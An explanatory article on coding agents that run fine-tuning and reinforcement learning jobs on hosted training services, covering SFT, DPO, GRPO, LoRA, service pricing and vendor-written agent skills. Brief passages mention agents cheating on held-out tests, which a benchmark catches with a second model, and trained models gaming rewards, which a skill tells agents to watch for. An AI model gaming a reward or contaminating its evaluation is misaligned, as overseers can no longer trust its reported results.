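# Coding agents that run fine-tuning and reinforcement learning jobs on hosted training services

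## What does fine-tuning a model involve, and what does a coding agent add?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further so that it does a particular job better. A developer takes a model with published weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour), trains it on more data, and saves the changed weights as a new model. This requires graphics processors (GPUs), which most people rent, and until recently it also required someone who could write and debug the training code. In 2025 and 2026 people began to hand that part to coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in which a language model runs commands, edits files and reads the results. The user types a request in ordinary English, and the agent prepares a training job, sends it to rented GPUs and reports back.

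The finished model contains no record of who did what. The agent may have done nearly everything, or it may only have filled in a form while a person chose the data and the training company's software chose the GPU. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of the steps in fine-tuning.

### From base model to assistant

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and its weights change until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The result is a base model, which can only continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the second stage, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common on the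 web. An instruction-tuned model, which its developer has trained further to answer requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

Post-training is everything done to a base model after pretraining to make it useful. Lambert compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team keeps for a season while it improves everything around it. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. Post-training can also take much less compute than pretraining. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took about 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for its base model, though post-training's share of compute has grown since.

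*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents do post-training, reports scores for four small base models on HumanEval, a set of exercises in completing Python functions. The base models solved 12.8% of the exercises on average, and the developers' own instruction-tuned versions solved 71.5%. Part of the gap arises because the test wraps each question in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply should begin, and base models perform badly with this format. With a few worked examples in the prompt and no chat template, the same base models reached 31.5%.

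### Three ways to train

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. A shop that wants a support assistant might collect thousands of customer messages with good employee replies. In one pair, a customer writes that a parcel shows as delivered but never came, and the employee apologises, asks for the order number and offers to trace it. The training program computes the probability the model gives each token of the employee's reply, based on the text before it, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token given a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30 and one given 50% has a loss of 0.69.

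This is the same loss that developers use in pretraining, but Lambert describes some differences in the details. The program leaves the customer's words out of the loss so that the model learns to write replies, not complaints. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, is usually ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. It is one of several settings, called hyperparameters, that someone has to choose before the run starts. Others are the number of examples in each step (the batch size) and the number of passes through the data (epochs). The quality of the replies matters a great deal because the model copies whatever they contain.

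Writing a perfect reply is often harder than saying which of two replies is better. **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** uses judgements of the easier sort: it trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow might get a brusque answer telling them to practise and stop overthinking, or a warmer one with the same advice, and an annotator picks the warmer. Earlier methods used such pairs to train a second model that scores answers, then used reinforcement learning to push the first model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the pairs directly, with no separate scoring model and no need to generate fresh answers during training. The loss for one pair is

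loss = −log σ( β · [Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)] )

Δ is the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the model in training and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a hyperparameter that governs how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so both values of Δ are zero, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets is 1.386, σ(0.1386) is about 0.535, and the loss has fallen to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly change the weights more than pairs it already ranks correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found this method at least as good as the older one for controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, on models of up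 to 6 billion parameters.

In **reinforcement learning (RL)**, the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This requires neither example answers nor pairs. For some tasks a short program can do the scoring, which researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, if Tom has three boxes of twelve pencils and gives away five, the program checks whether the model's final number is 31. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the checker finds the answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. An RL environment is a set of such tasks, together with the scoring rule and any tools the model may use.

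The version of RL that appears most often in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers the pencil question four times and gets rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers it in the second and third. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact size of the advantages depends on the convention. If the software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, as many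 statistics packages do by default, the advantages shrink to about ±0.87 but keep their signs.

The formula gives every answer an advantage of zero when all four are right or all four are wrong, because every reward then equals the mean. The model learns nothing from such groups, which are common when the problems are too easy or too hard for it. If the model has a 5% chance of solving a problem, all four attempts will fail about 81% of the time, and the GPU time spent on them is wasted. If one of the four succeeds, the right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58 each. Many developers therefore test the problems first and, as Lambert reports, keep only those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Whoever sets up an RL run has to choose suitable problems or confirm that someone already has.

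Two further terms keep training steady. One limits how much an answer's advantage can change its tokens' probabilities in one update, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers and scored them with a trained model rather than a simple checker. It reported a score of 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 46.8% for the same model after SFT alone.

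### LoRA: training a small part of the model

All three methods can change every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way round this, and it combines with any of them. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix alone and training only a correction to it, in the form of two thin matrices multiplied together:

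W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

W₀ is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and it stays fixed. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is a small number that the developer picks. The constant α scales the correction BA. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero and training begins from exactly the original model.

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 4096 × 16 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 1/128 as many. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8, which would halve that total. Adjusting fewer numbers also saves memory during training, because the standard training algorithm keeps two running averages for each number it adjusts. Hu and colleagues cut the GPU memory for training GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes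 to 350 gigabytes. With rank-4 corrections to two matrices in each layer, the file saved after training shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can add the correction to W₀ after training, and the model then runs as fast as before.

It is less settled whether LoRA loses quality compared with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues trained 0.8 million parameters instead of 355 million in one older model and averaged 89.0 on a group of language-understanding tests, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. In its guide to training with agents, *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, claims only that LoRA keeps "most of the quality" of full fine-tuning. On a small budget the difference often doesn't matter, because full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model does not fit on the single GPU that the budget allows.

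### The agent, its scaffold and its skills

Many people do all of the above with a script and a rented GPU. A coding agent can write the script, run it, look at the results and try again. Rank and colleagues divide an agent into a language model and a scaffold, which is the software around the model, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or the open-source OpenCode. The scaffold sends the model the context, meaning the request and everything that has happened so far. The model replies with text that may include a tool call, such as an instruction to run a command. The scaffold carries out the call, adds the output to the context and sends it all back, repeating this until the model stops calling tools. The usual tools read and write files, run shell commands, search files or the web, and help the model keep track of a long session. The scaffold also controls which actions need a person's permission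 and compresses the context when it grows too long.

A run by Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code illustrates the loop. Rank and colleagues gave the agent the base version of Gemma-3-4B, one GPU and ten hours to raise the model's HumanEval score. The agent listed seven tasks, checked the clock and the GPU, and tested the untrained model on 20 questions, of which it solved none. It then searched the web for a dataset and wrote a script for SFT with LoRA. The first training run used 203,178 examples. After almost six hours it was 38% done, with nine hours remaining, when it hit a time limit and stopped. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, and this training run finished. The evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent found and downloaded it. The model scored 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%,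 by which point the agent had taken 104 turns and used $4.62 in model fees.

A fixed script would have stopped at the first crash. The agent read the error and shrank the job, which is useful to anyone who cannot do that themselves. But the agent had also chosen the oversized job, and simple arithmetic early in the run would have shown that it needed about fifteen hours, when the budget was ten.

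In that experiment the agent had to work out its own recipe, but agents often have a skill to help them, which is a folder of written instructions and scripts for one kind of task. The scaffold typically shows the model only a short description of each installed skill at first. When a request matches a description, the model reads the full instructions into its context and runs the scripts if needed. Hugging Face describes its training skill as teaching Claude which GPU suits which model and when to use LoRA, but the model only reads text that people wrote beforehand during the session, and its weights do not change. For example, the skill switches to LoRA for models above 3 billion parameters. An agent that does this is following an instruction, so its choice reveals little about what it would have done without the skill.

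### Why the test questions have to stay out of the training data

A model can score well on questions it was trained on by repeating the answers, in which case its score does not predict how well it will answer new ones. Developers therefore set aside some questions, called the held-out test set, and use them only to measure the model. The agent in the Gemma run enforced this rule with a script that searched the training data for more than 70 function names from HumanEval and dropped any example that contained one. Rank and colleagues use a second language model to inspect each run for cheating, instead of relying on the agent to be careful, and they give any run it catches the score of the untrained model.

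A milder form of the problem arises without cheating. Someone who trains ten versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has picked partly for luck on those questions. The usual remedy is to choose between versions using a third set of questions and save the test set for one final measurement. Luck matters more when the test set is small. On 150 questions, a score of 37.3% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so the rise from 28.7% to 37.3% in the Gemma run probably reflects a real improvement, though chance could account for a good part of it.

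### Eight decisions

Every fine-tuning project, with or without an agent, involves the same eight decisions.

1. **The goal and the measure of success.** What the model should do better, and which number will show it. "Better at support" is a goal; the share of test conversations that a reviewer accepts is a measure.
2. **The base model.** Which model to start from, and how large. A developer may also start from an instruction-tuned model, which already knows the format of a conversation.
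3. **The data.** Examples for SFT, pairs for DPO, or problems with a scoring rule for RL: where they come from, which to drop, and whether the format is right. DPO software, for instance, may expect columns named exactly "chosen" and "rejected".
4. **The training method.** SFT, DPO, RL or several in a row, and whether to train every weight or use LoRA.
5. **Hardware and hyperparameters.** The type of GPU, the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs, the rank.
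6. **Running and repairing the job.** Starting it, watching the loss, and dealing with crashes, time limits and missing files.
7. **Evaluation.** Which held-out questions to use, how to score them, and what to compare the result with.
8. **Accepting the result or stopping.** Whether the model is good enough, whether another attempt is worth the money, and when to give up.

The person who wrote the prompt, the people who built the tooling or the agent can make each decision. The tooling consists of the scaffold, the skills and the training service, and its builders make decisions in advance by setting defaults, writing rules into skills or limiting what the service will run. The agent decides whatever the prompt and the tooling leave open. If the prompt asks it to fine-tune a named model on a named dataset, it has no say over the second and third decisions. In the Gemma run, the agent had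 to choose the data, the method, the settings and the repairs.

Later sections use this list to establish who decided what in each demonstration. Some decisions are hard to attribute. When an agent proposes a GPU that its skill recommends and the person types "yes", the agent, the skill and the person all contribute to the choice. But the recommendation came from the tooling, and the person's approval matters only as far as they could judge the recommendation.

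## Which parts of the work does a hosted training service do itself?

The agent in the Gemma run had a GPU to itself and wrote nearly everything that ran on it. Hosted training services take over varying amounts of this work. The caller, meaning the person or agent who orders the training, can rent a bare GPU machine and do everything. A job runner such as Hugging Face Jobs runs a finished script. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, does the heavy computation while the caller writes the training loop. Prime Intellect, a company that rents out GPUs and develops open training software, also runs the loop on the platform it launched as Lab, where the caller fills in a configuration file.

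| Task | Rented machine | Job runner | Tinker | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying data, scoring rule and test questions | caller | caller | caller | caller, or a published environment |
| Writing the training loop | caller | caller | caller | service |
| Computing the weight updates | caller's code | caller's code | service | service |
| Choosing the GPU | caller | caller | service | either |
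| Releasing the GPU afterwards | caller | service | service | service |
| Making sure the weights get saved | caller | caller | caller | caller |

A run in which the caller forgets the last of these tasks can finish without an error and leave no model behind.

### A rented machine

Reinforcement learning shows how much a bare machine leaves to the caller, because it needs several programs at once. Prime Intellect's open-source training software, prime-rl, has three. The inference server runs the current model and produces answers. The orchestrator hands out tasks, collects the scored answers and assembles them into batches. The trainer updates the weights from each batch, and the inference server then loads the new weights. Prime Intellect gives a separate command for starting each program by hand, so a whole run looks roughly like this:

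```
connect to the rented machine
install prime-rl and download the base model
uv run inference ...       # answers tasks with the current weights
uv run orchestrator ...    # hands out tasks, collects scores
uv run trainer ...         # updates the weights
copy the trained weights somewhere else
delete the machine
```

The rental company maintains the hardware and its power supply, but the customer has to deal with most other problems. The model may not fit in the GPU's memory, two libraries may be incompatible, or one of the three programs may crash while the other two wait for it. An agent can often fix such problems by reading the error messages, but the customer pays for the machine in the meantime. Prime Intellect deducts the price of an active machine from the customer's credit every minute and deletes the machine when the credit runs out. Its "spot" machines use spare capacity at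 discounts of up to 90%, but demand from other customers can interrupt them at any time. If an agent finishes overnight and asks for permission to delete the machine, the customer keeps paying until someone answers.

### A job runner

Hugging Face Jobs removes the need to log in to a machine at all. The caller writes a training script and submits it with one command, in which they name the hardware and set a time limit:

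```
hf jobs uv run --flavor a10g-large --timeout 3h --secrets HF_TOKEN train.py
```

Hugging Face finds a machine with the requested GPU (here an A10G, a mid-range card), installs the packages listed at the top of the script, runs the script, and shows its printed output as a log. It releases the machine when the script ends or the three hours are up. The secret in the command is an access token, which the script needs to upload the finished model to the user's account. Without the upload, the model is lost because the job's disk is not kept after the job ends.

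The job can cost no more than the time limit multiplied by the hourly rate, so the caller can't run up a bill on a forgotten machine. Every job also starts from a clean installation, so leftovers from an earlier experiment can't break it. But Hugging Face runs whatever script it receives. A script with the wrong learning rate will run to the end, and one that needs fifteen hours will stop after three. The Gemma agent's oversized first run would have failed in the same way here, and the partly trained weights would have been lost unless the script had uploaded checkpoints. Hugging Face's training skill includes ready-made scripts that an agent can use for such jobs.

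Job runners charge for GPU time. One example is RunComfy, a smaller service that also takes training jobs and lets the caller pick the GPU. In June 2026, its *Pricing & Billing* page listed an H100, a data-centre GPU, at $4.49 an hour and the newer H200 at $5.25. A three-hour job on an H100 therefore cost $13.47, and subscribers paid about a fifth less.

### Tinker

Thinking Machines launched Tinker on 1 October 2025. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service assigns the hardware and recovers from errors automatically, and that it uses LoRA to keep costs down. When Tinker became generally available on 12 December, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the service now offered Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, which is far too large for the single GPUs that most users rent.

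The caller's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends requests over the internet. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the product page, describes four basic calls. `sample` generates text from the model. `forward_backward` takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which each trainable weight should move to reduce the loss. `optim_step` moves the weights. `save_state` stores them so that training can resume later. For supervised fine-tuning the loop needs little more than `forward_backward` and `optim_step` on one batch after another. A GRPO loop looks like this:

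```
model = LoRA copy of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, rank 32
repeat 100 times:
    sampler = snapshot of the model's current weights
    for each of 128 problems:
        answers = sampler.sample(problem, 16 answers)
        rewards = check(answers)             # on the caller's computer
        advantages = rewards - mean(rewards)
    model.forward_backward(all answers, all advantages)
    model.optim_step(learning rate)
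    now and then: model.save_state()
```

In the earlier pencil problem, the program sends the question to Thinking Machines and gets sixteen answers back. The caller's own code checks each answer for the number 31 and gives it a reward of 1 or 0, so Thinking Machines doesn't need to know how the scoring works. The program subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward to get its advantage, then sends the answers and advantages back, and the service's GPUs compute the gradient. The weights don't change until the program calls `optim_step`. The loop then takes a new snapshot, and the next answers come from the updated model.

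The loop subtracts the group mean from each reward but, unlike the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, does not divide by the standard deviation. A group with half its answers right therefore gets advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 instead of +1 and −1. Thinking Machines' sample code does the same, and a caller can switch to the *DeepSeekMath* formula by changing one line. On a service that supplies the whole loop, the caller can switch only if the company provides a setting for it.

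Thinking Machines handles failures on its side. If a GPU breaks down during a request, the company restores the training state on another GPU and repeats the work while the caller's program waits. The caller also can't run out of GPU memory or fail to copy new weights from the training machines to the ones that generate answers. But the service doesn't protect the training loop, which runs on the caller's computer. If the caller's laptop goes to sleep, training stops and can resume only from the last saved state.

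Some mistakes produce no error message. SkillsMP's *Tinker Research*, a copy of instructions that Thinking Machines wrote for coding agents, lists common ones. A program that doesn't switch to a new snapshot keeps sampling from the old weights. Picking the wrong renderer, the code that formats a conversation with the model's chat template, silently corrupts the training of models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. The most common performance mistake is waiting for each call to return before sending the next, which makes the run much slower.

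Thinking Machines charges for tokens instead of GPU time, so a caller who stops for an hour to read the model's answers pays only for any storage during that time. It has separate rates for reading prompts, generating answers and training. Its *Models & Pricing* listed these prices in mid-November 2026. The last column shows Prime Intellect's May prices for a similar service that has since closed, according to its *Models & Pricing*.

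| Model | Tinker, November 2026: read / generate / train, $ per million tokens | Prime Intellect, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | not offered | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 / 1.005 / 0.737 | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.30 / 0.807 / 1.463 | 0.20 / 0.60 / 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.33 / 0.84 / 0.737 | 0.25 / 0.75 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1.65 / 7.50 / 6.60 | 1.00 / 3.00 / 4.00 |
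| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 6.00 / 25.00 / 32.00 | not offered |

On Tinker, the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss model costs half as much to train as the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Thinking Machines sets its prices by the parameters in use, and gpt-oss is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for any one token. The price per token also rises with input length. Training Kimi-K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and $15.40 with inputs of up to 128,000.

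Suppose a shop has 10,000 support conversations of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens in total. One pass of supervised fine-tuning costs $2.20 on Qwen3-8B, at $0.44 per million tokens, or $160 on Kimi-K3.1-Pro. The GRPO loop above costs more because it also generates its training data. If every answer is 256 tokens long, each round generates and then trains on about 524,000 tokens, which costs about $1.19 on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, excluding prompts. A hundred rounds cost about $119.

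Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimated that training small models costs two to four times as much on Tinker as on raw GPUs, but found Tinker cheap for large mixture-of-experts models and occasional experiments. He writes for Beam, which sells GPU computing, so the estimate favours his employer's business. It also leaves out the labour of running the machines, which Tinker's customers mainly pay to avoid.

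In November, Thinking Machines' Tinker service offered models ranging from Qwen3.5-4B to Kimi-K3.1-Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Only two were base models in the strict sense, both from the Qwen3.5 family. Thinking Machines removes models often. It retired nineteen on 12 June 2026, including all six of its Llama models. Tinker trains only LoRA adapters. Thinking Machines says its research found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning "with the right setup", while Hugging Face makes the weaker claim that LoRA gives "most of the quality".

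The customers whose results Thinking Machines advertises still decided what to teach their models. Mantic, a forecasting company, collected about 10,000 questions with known outcomes, paired them with research gathered in advance, and rewarded the model for probabilities that fitted the outcomes. The model's score on unseen questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a logarithmic scale. Thinking Machines publishes a forecasting example alongside this result, but notes that it does not reproduce Mantic's pipeline.

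Other companies divide the work in the same way. In one service from Fireworks, which hosts open models, the caller's Python loop runs locally and builds the batches and rewards, while shared GPUs train the model and generate the answers. This service is also limited to LoRA, and customers who want to train every weight have to use dedicated machines.

### Prime Intellect's configuration file

Prime Intellect opened Lab to the public on 10 February 2026. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (2026) promised reinforcement learning without "the headaches of low-level algorithm details". In the version that Prime Intellect's *Releasing Lab* announced later that year, a complete run needed eight lines:

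```
model = "Qwen/Qwen3.5-0.8B"
max_steps = 100              # rounds of training
batch_size = 128             # answers per round
rollouts_per_example = 8     # answers per task
[sampling]
max_tokens = 2048            # longest answer allowed
[[env]]
id = "primeintellect/reverse-text"   # tasks and scoring rule
```

The caller submitted this file with one command. Prime Intellect started an orchestrator for the run, generated the answers, scored them with the environment's rule, trained a LoRA adapter and updated the inference servers with the latest weights. According to Prime Intellect's *What is Lab?*, many customers' runs shared the same trainers and inference servers, which allowed the company to charge per token. At the May prices, the run's 12,800 answers of at most 2,048 tokens each would have cost no more than about $3.15, not counting the prompts.

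Because the caller doesn't write the training loop, it can't introduce the stale-snapshot bug that can spoil a Tinker run. The file above also sets no learning rate or LoRA rank, so Prime Intellect's defaults applied to both. The same setting can mean different things on the two services. `batch_size` here counts answers, so 128 means sixteen problems with eight answers each. In Tinker's sample code for reinforcement learning, 128 means 128 problems with sixteen answers each, or 2,048 answers. An agent that copied the number from one service to the other would change the size of the run without any warning.

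Prime Intellect has since closed this shared service. Sacra, a research firm, describes hosted training there as billed per GPU-hour as of October 2026. The replacement trains all the weights, by reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, on GPUs that it reserves for each run. The sample file in Prime Intellect's *Getting Started* had grown to 31 lines by late November, and the caller now sets the number of GPUs and the learning rate. Here is the part that would have been unnecessary before:

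```
[ckpt]               # save the weights
interval = 100       # after round 100
[deployment]
num_train_gpus = 1   # for the trainer
num_infer_gpus = 1   # for generating answers
[trainer.optim]
lr = 3e-6            # learning rate
```

In Prime Intellect's guide to a full run, the caller first creates a storage volume for the weights, then chooses an environment and tests the untrained model on it. The company advises a starting reward of roughly 10% to 80%, close to the range Lambert reports. The caller then picks a model, writes the file and launches the run. The launch command prints the type of GPU and its hourly rate. If the file contains an error or asks for too many GPUs, the system rejects it with a reason before reserving any GPUs, so an agent can correct the mistake for free. Once the run starts, the caller can follow the rewards and read individual answers on a web page or in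 the terminal.

Prime Intellect has no fixed price list for this service and refers customers to the command `prime train models`, which prints the available models and the current price of each type of GPU, optionally in a machine-readable format. Because billing is hourly, a slow scoring program makes a run more expensive, since customers pay for both the training GPU and the inference GPU even while they are idle.

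The new service does less for the caller at the end of a run. Saving is off by default, and Prime Intellect removes the run's machines when training finishes, so a caller who forgets both the `[ckpt]` block and the storage volume is left with charts but no model. Saved weights come in a format that ordinary software can't load. Converting them requires a settings file and a machine with a GPU. As of late November, Prime Intellect did not store the settings file with the weights, so the caller had to ask the company's support staff for it. An agent could run every earlier step from a terminal, but it had to wait for a person to reply to this request.

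### Instructions for the coding agent

Hosted training involves many details that an agent can get wrong, so some services have started writing manuals for agents. The *Tinker Cookbook*, Thinking Machines' library of sample code, includes two skills that Claude Code users can install with a couple of commands. The research skill covers planning and running experiments, and the debug skill covers diagnosing slow or broken runs. Claude also loads them on its own when a request fits, such as "set up SFT training".

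The research skill puts the steps in a fixed order. After studying the problem and the type of model, the agent has to "Set up evaluation FIRST", before any training, using the Cookbook's existing benchmarks where possible. It then converts three to five training examples back into text and reads them, because data formatting is the main source of silent errors, according to SkillsMP's copy of the skill. Next it writes a plan with a hypothesis, a comparison and a criterion for success. The first run uses a tiny model for a few steps. In later runs the agent has to check the log within the first five to ten steps and read the model's answers for signs that the model is gaming the reward.

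The skill also answers questions that a beginner would struggle with. It suggests learning rates of 0.0001 to 0.0005 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.00001 to 0.00004 for reinforcement learning, a LoRA rank of 32 for both, and a β of 0.1 for DPO. Thinking Machines tells the agent to start from the closest sample program and modify it. An agent that tests the untrained model first and picks a sensible learning rate on Tinker may therefore be following Thinking Machines' instructions. The user has a smaller role. The agent is supposed to clarify the hypothesis with the user when exploring a new idea, but is then responsible for everything from planning to analysis ("You own the full loop").

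Prime Intellect's `prime lab setup` command prepares a whole folder for a coding agent. It creates a Python project, installs `verifiers`, the company's library for building RL environments, and adds sample configuration files. It also adds an AGENTS.md file with general instructions and a pointer directing Claude to that file. Prime Intellect's April 2026 documentation lists five agents that the command supports: Codex, Claude, Cursor, OpenCode and Amp. The folder includes skills that, according to Prime Intellect, cover creating, finding, reviewing and testing environments, improving prompts, training, and brainstorming.

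Prime Intellect prescribes procedures in these skills much as Thinking Machines does. Its *Create Environments* skill has the agent generate a template, install it and test it on five tasks with a small commercial model. Before a long training run, Prime Intellect requires the agent to ask the user whether the environment should be public or private, since a public one could expose a company's data.

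Prime Intellect's quickstart page from June 2026 gives users a first prompt to paste into the agent. The prompt states the goal, a model for mathematical reasoning, and tells the agent to propose an environment, devise a way to generate practice data, test the starting model, inspect the results and decide what to improve. It sets the order of the steps, and the agent has to work out the details of each. Prime Intellect says that recent coding agents can often build environments of low to medium complexity in one attempt, given this folder and a detailed enough prompt. Its evidence is a calendar-scheduling environment that OpenCode built with the model Codex 5.3. This is a single success chosen by the vendor, so it does not show how often agents succeed, and Prime Intellect's own staff wrote the prompt.

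By late 2026, at least three training services shipped skills for coding agents: Hugging Face, Thinking Machines and Prime Intellect. RunComfy and Prime Intellect give the address of a plain-text index formatted for language models at the top of documentation pages, and Thinking Machines publishes its prices as a data file so that scripts can estimate costs.

Written instructions go out of date when the service changes. The first code example in the *Tinker Cookbook*'s README used Llama-3.2-1B, which Thinking Machines retired in June 2026. In the research skill, Thinking Machines warns that its list of models may be old and gives the address of the current list. Prime Intellect's walkthrough for coding agents used to end with deploying a LoRA adapter. The company has since added a note that the shared LoRA service and the deployment step no longer exist.

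## What did Claude Code and Codex do in the Hugging Face demonstrations?

In December 2025 Hugging Face published two tutorials for its training skill, one with Claude Code on the 4th and one with Codex on the 11th. Both use Qwen3-0.6B, a small instruction-tuned model from Alibaba, and a dataset of problems and solutions from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The Claude Code tutorial follows a single training job from the request to the finished model. The Codex tutorial also tests the model before and after training and has the agent keep a written report up to date.

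### Claude Code, 4 December

The user installs the skill, logs in to Hugging Face with an access token and types one sentence:

```
Fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B on the open-r1/codeforces-cots dataset for instruction following.
```

In Hugging Face's walkthrough, Claude first checks that the training software can read the dataset's format. It picks t4-small, the cheapest GPU machine on offer, and fills in a training script. Before submitting the job, it shows the user the machine's price (about $0.75 an hour), the estimated time and cost (20 minutes and $0.30) and a name for the finished model. The user can change any of these, ask for different training settings or approve the job. Claude then submits the script to Hugging Face Jobs and reports a job number, with a link to live charts in Trackio, Hugging Face's tool for tracking experiments. The user can close the terminal and later ask how the job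 is going, and Claude reads the logs and summarises them. At the end, the script uploads the model to the user's account. On request, Claude submits another job that converts the model to GGUF, a file format for running models on an ordinary computer.

The user named the model and the dataset but gave no measure of success. Hugging Face reports no test score from before or after training, so a reader can't tell whether the model improved. The only sign of progress is the loss on the training examples. The dataset also suits the goal badly, because Qwen3-0.6B already follows instructions and solutions to competition problems mostly teach it programming. Claude doesn't question this mismatch in the tutorial.

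Much of the tutorial's printed output is illustrative. Its job number, `abc123xyz`, also appears in a sample reply in an early version of the skill, where the job takes two hours and costs about $10. In the tutorial's status update, the job has been running for 45 minutes and has about 20 left, although Claude had estimated 20 minutes in total. Hugging Face says the whole demonstration cost about thirty cents, but elsewhere in the tutorial it puts a full run on a model this small at $1 to $2. Neither figure includes fees for Claude or the paid Hugging Face plan that Jobs requires. In the Gemma run, the model fees came to $4.62, though a session that submits one job needs far fewer turns.

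### What the skill had already settled

Claude's choice of GPU took little judgement, because Hugging Face had put a table in the skill that goes from model size to machine. The early version, which Hugging Face named `trl` after its training library, differs somewhat from the guidance in the tutorial:

| Parameters in the model | Early skill: machine and hourly price | Tutorial: machine and cost of a full run |
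|---|---|---|
| under 1 billion | t4-small, $0.75 | t4-small, $1–2 |
| 1–3 billion | t4-medium or l4x1, $1.50–2.50 | t4-medium or a10g-small, $5–15 |
| 3–7 billion | a10g-small or a10g-large, $3.50–5 | a10g-large or a100-large with LoRA, $15–40 |
| 7–13 billion | a10g-large or a100-large with LoRA, $5–10 | not suitable |
| over 13 billion | a100-large or two A10G cards, with LoRA, $10–20 | not suitable |

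The last two rows contradict the tutorial's opening, where Hugging Face promises training for models of up to 70 billion parameters. A reader pointed this out in the comments and guessed that the real limit was 7 billion. In the Codex tutorial a week later, Hugging Face gave the range as 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Neither tutorial includes a run on a model near the upper limit.

The threshold for using LoRA also dropped, from 7 billion parameters in the early skill to 3 billion in the tutorial. Yet the early skill's sample script applies LoRA, at rank 16, to a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The instructions recommend starting from this script, so an agent that follows them will use LoRA on a small model unless it removes LoRA from the script.

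Hugging Face was stricter about data formats, and it attributes more than half of all training failures to format problems. The agent has to run a ready-made inspection script on any unfamiliar dataset before it rents a GPU. The inspection takes less than a minute and costs about a cent. For each training method, it labels the dataset ready, needs mapping or incompatible. DPO requires columns named `prompt`, `chosen` and `rejected`, and Hugging Face estimates that 90% of preference datasets use other names. If a dataset's columns are named `instruction`, `chosen_response` and `rejected_response`, the script prints the code that renames them, and the agent pastes it into the training script. Hugging Face doesn't publish the data behind either figure.

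Other rules prevent expensive mistakes. The agent must set a time limit of at least one to two hours, because the default of 30 minutes is too short for most training, and must allow an extra 20 to 30% for loading and uploading. It must include Trackio in every script. It must not keep checking on a job, so the user in the tutorial has to ask for progress.

The two documents conflict on whether the user approves a job before the agent submits it. In the early skill, Hugging Face instructed the agent to write the script and submit it immediately, without pausing for the user. Someone who installed that version would have relied on Claude Code's own permission prompts for a chance to approve the job. In the tutorial, the user can change anything before approving, including the training settings. But the summary leaves out the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether the job uses LoRA,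 so the user would have to know to ask about them.

The early skill also describes a way to do the same job without an agent. Hugging Face's `trl-jobs` package needs only a model and a dataset, so the equivalent of the user's sentence is roughly:

```
trl-jobs sft --model_name Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B --dataset_name open-r1/codeforces-cots
```

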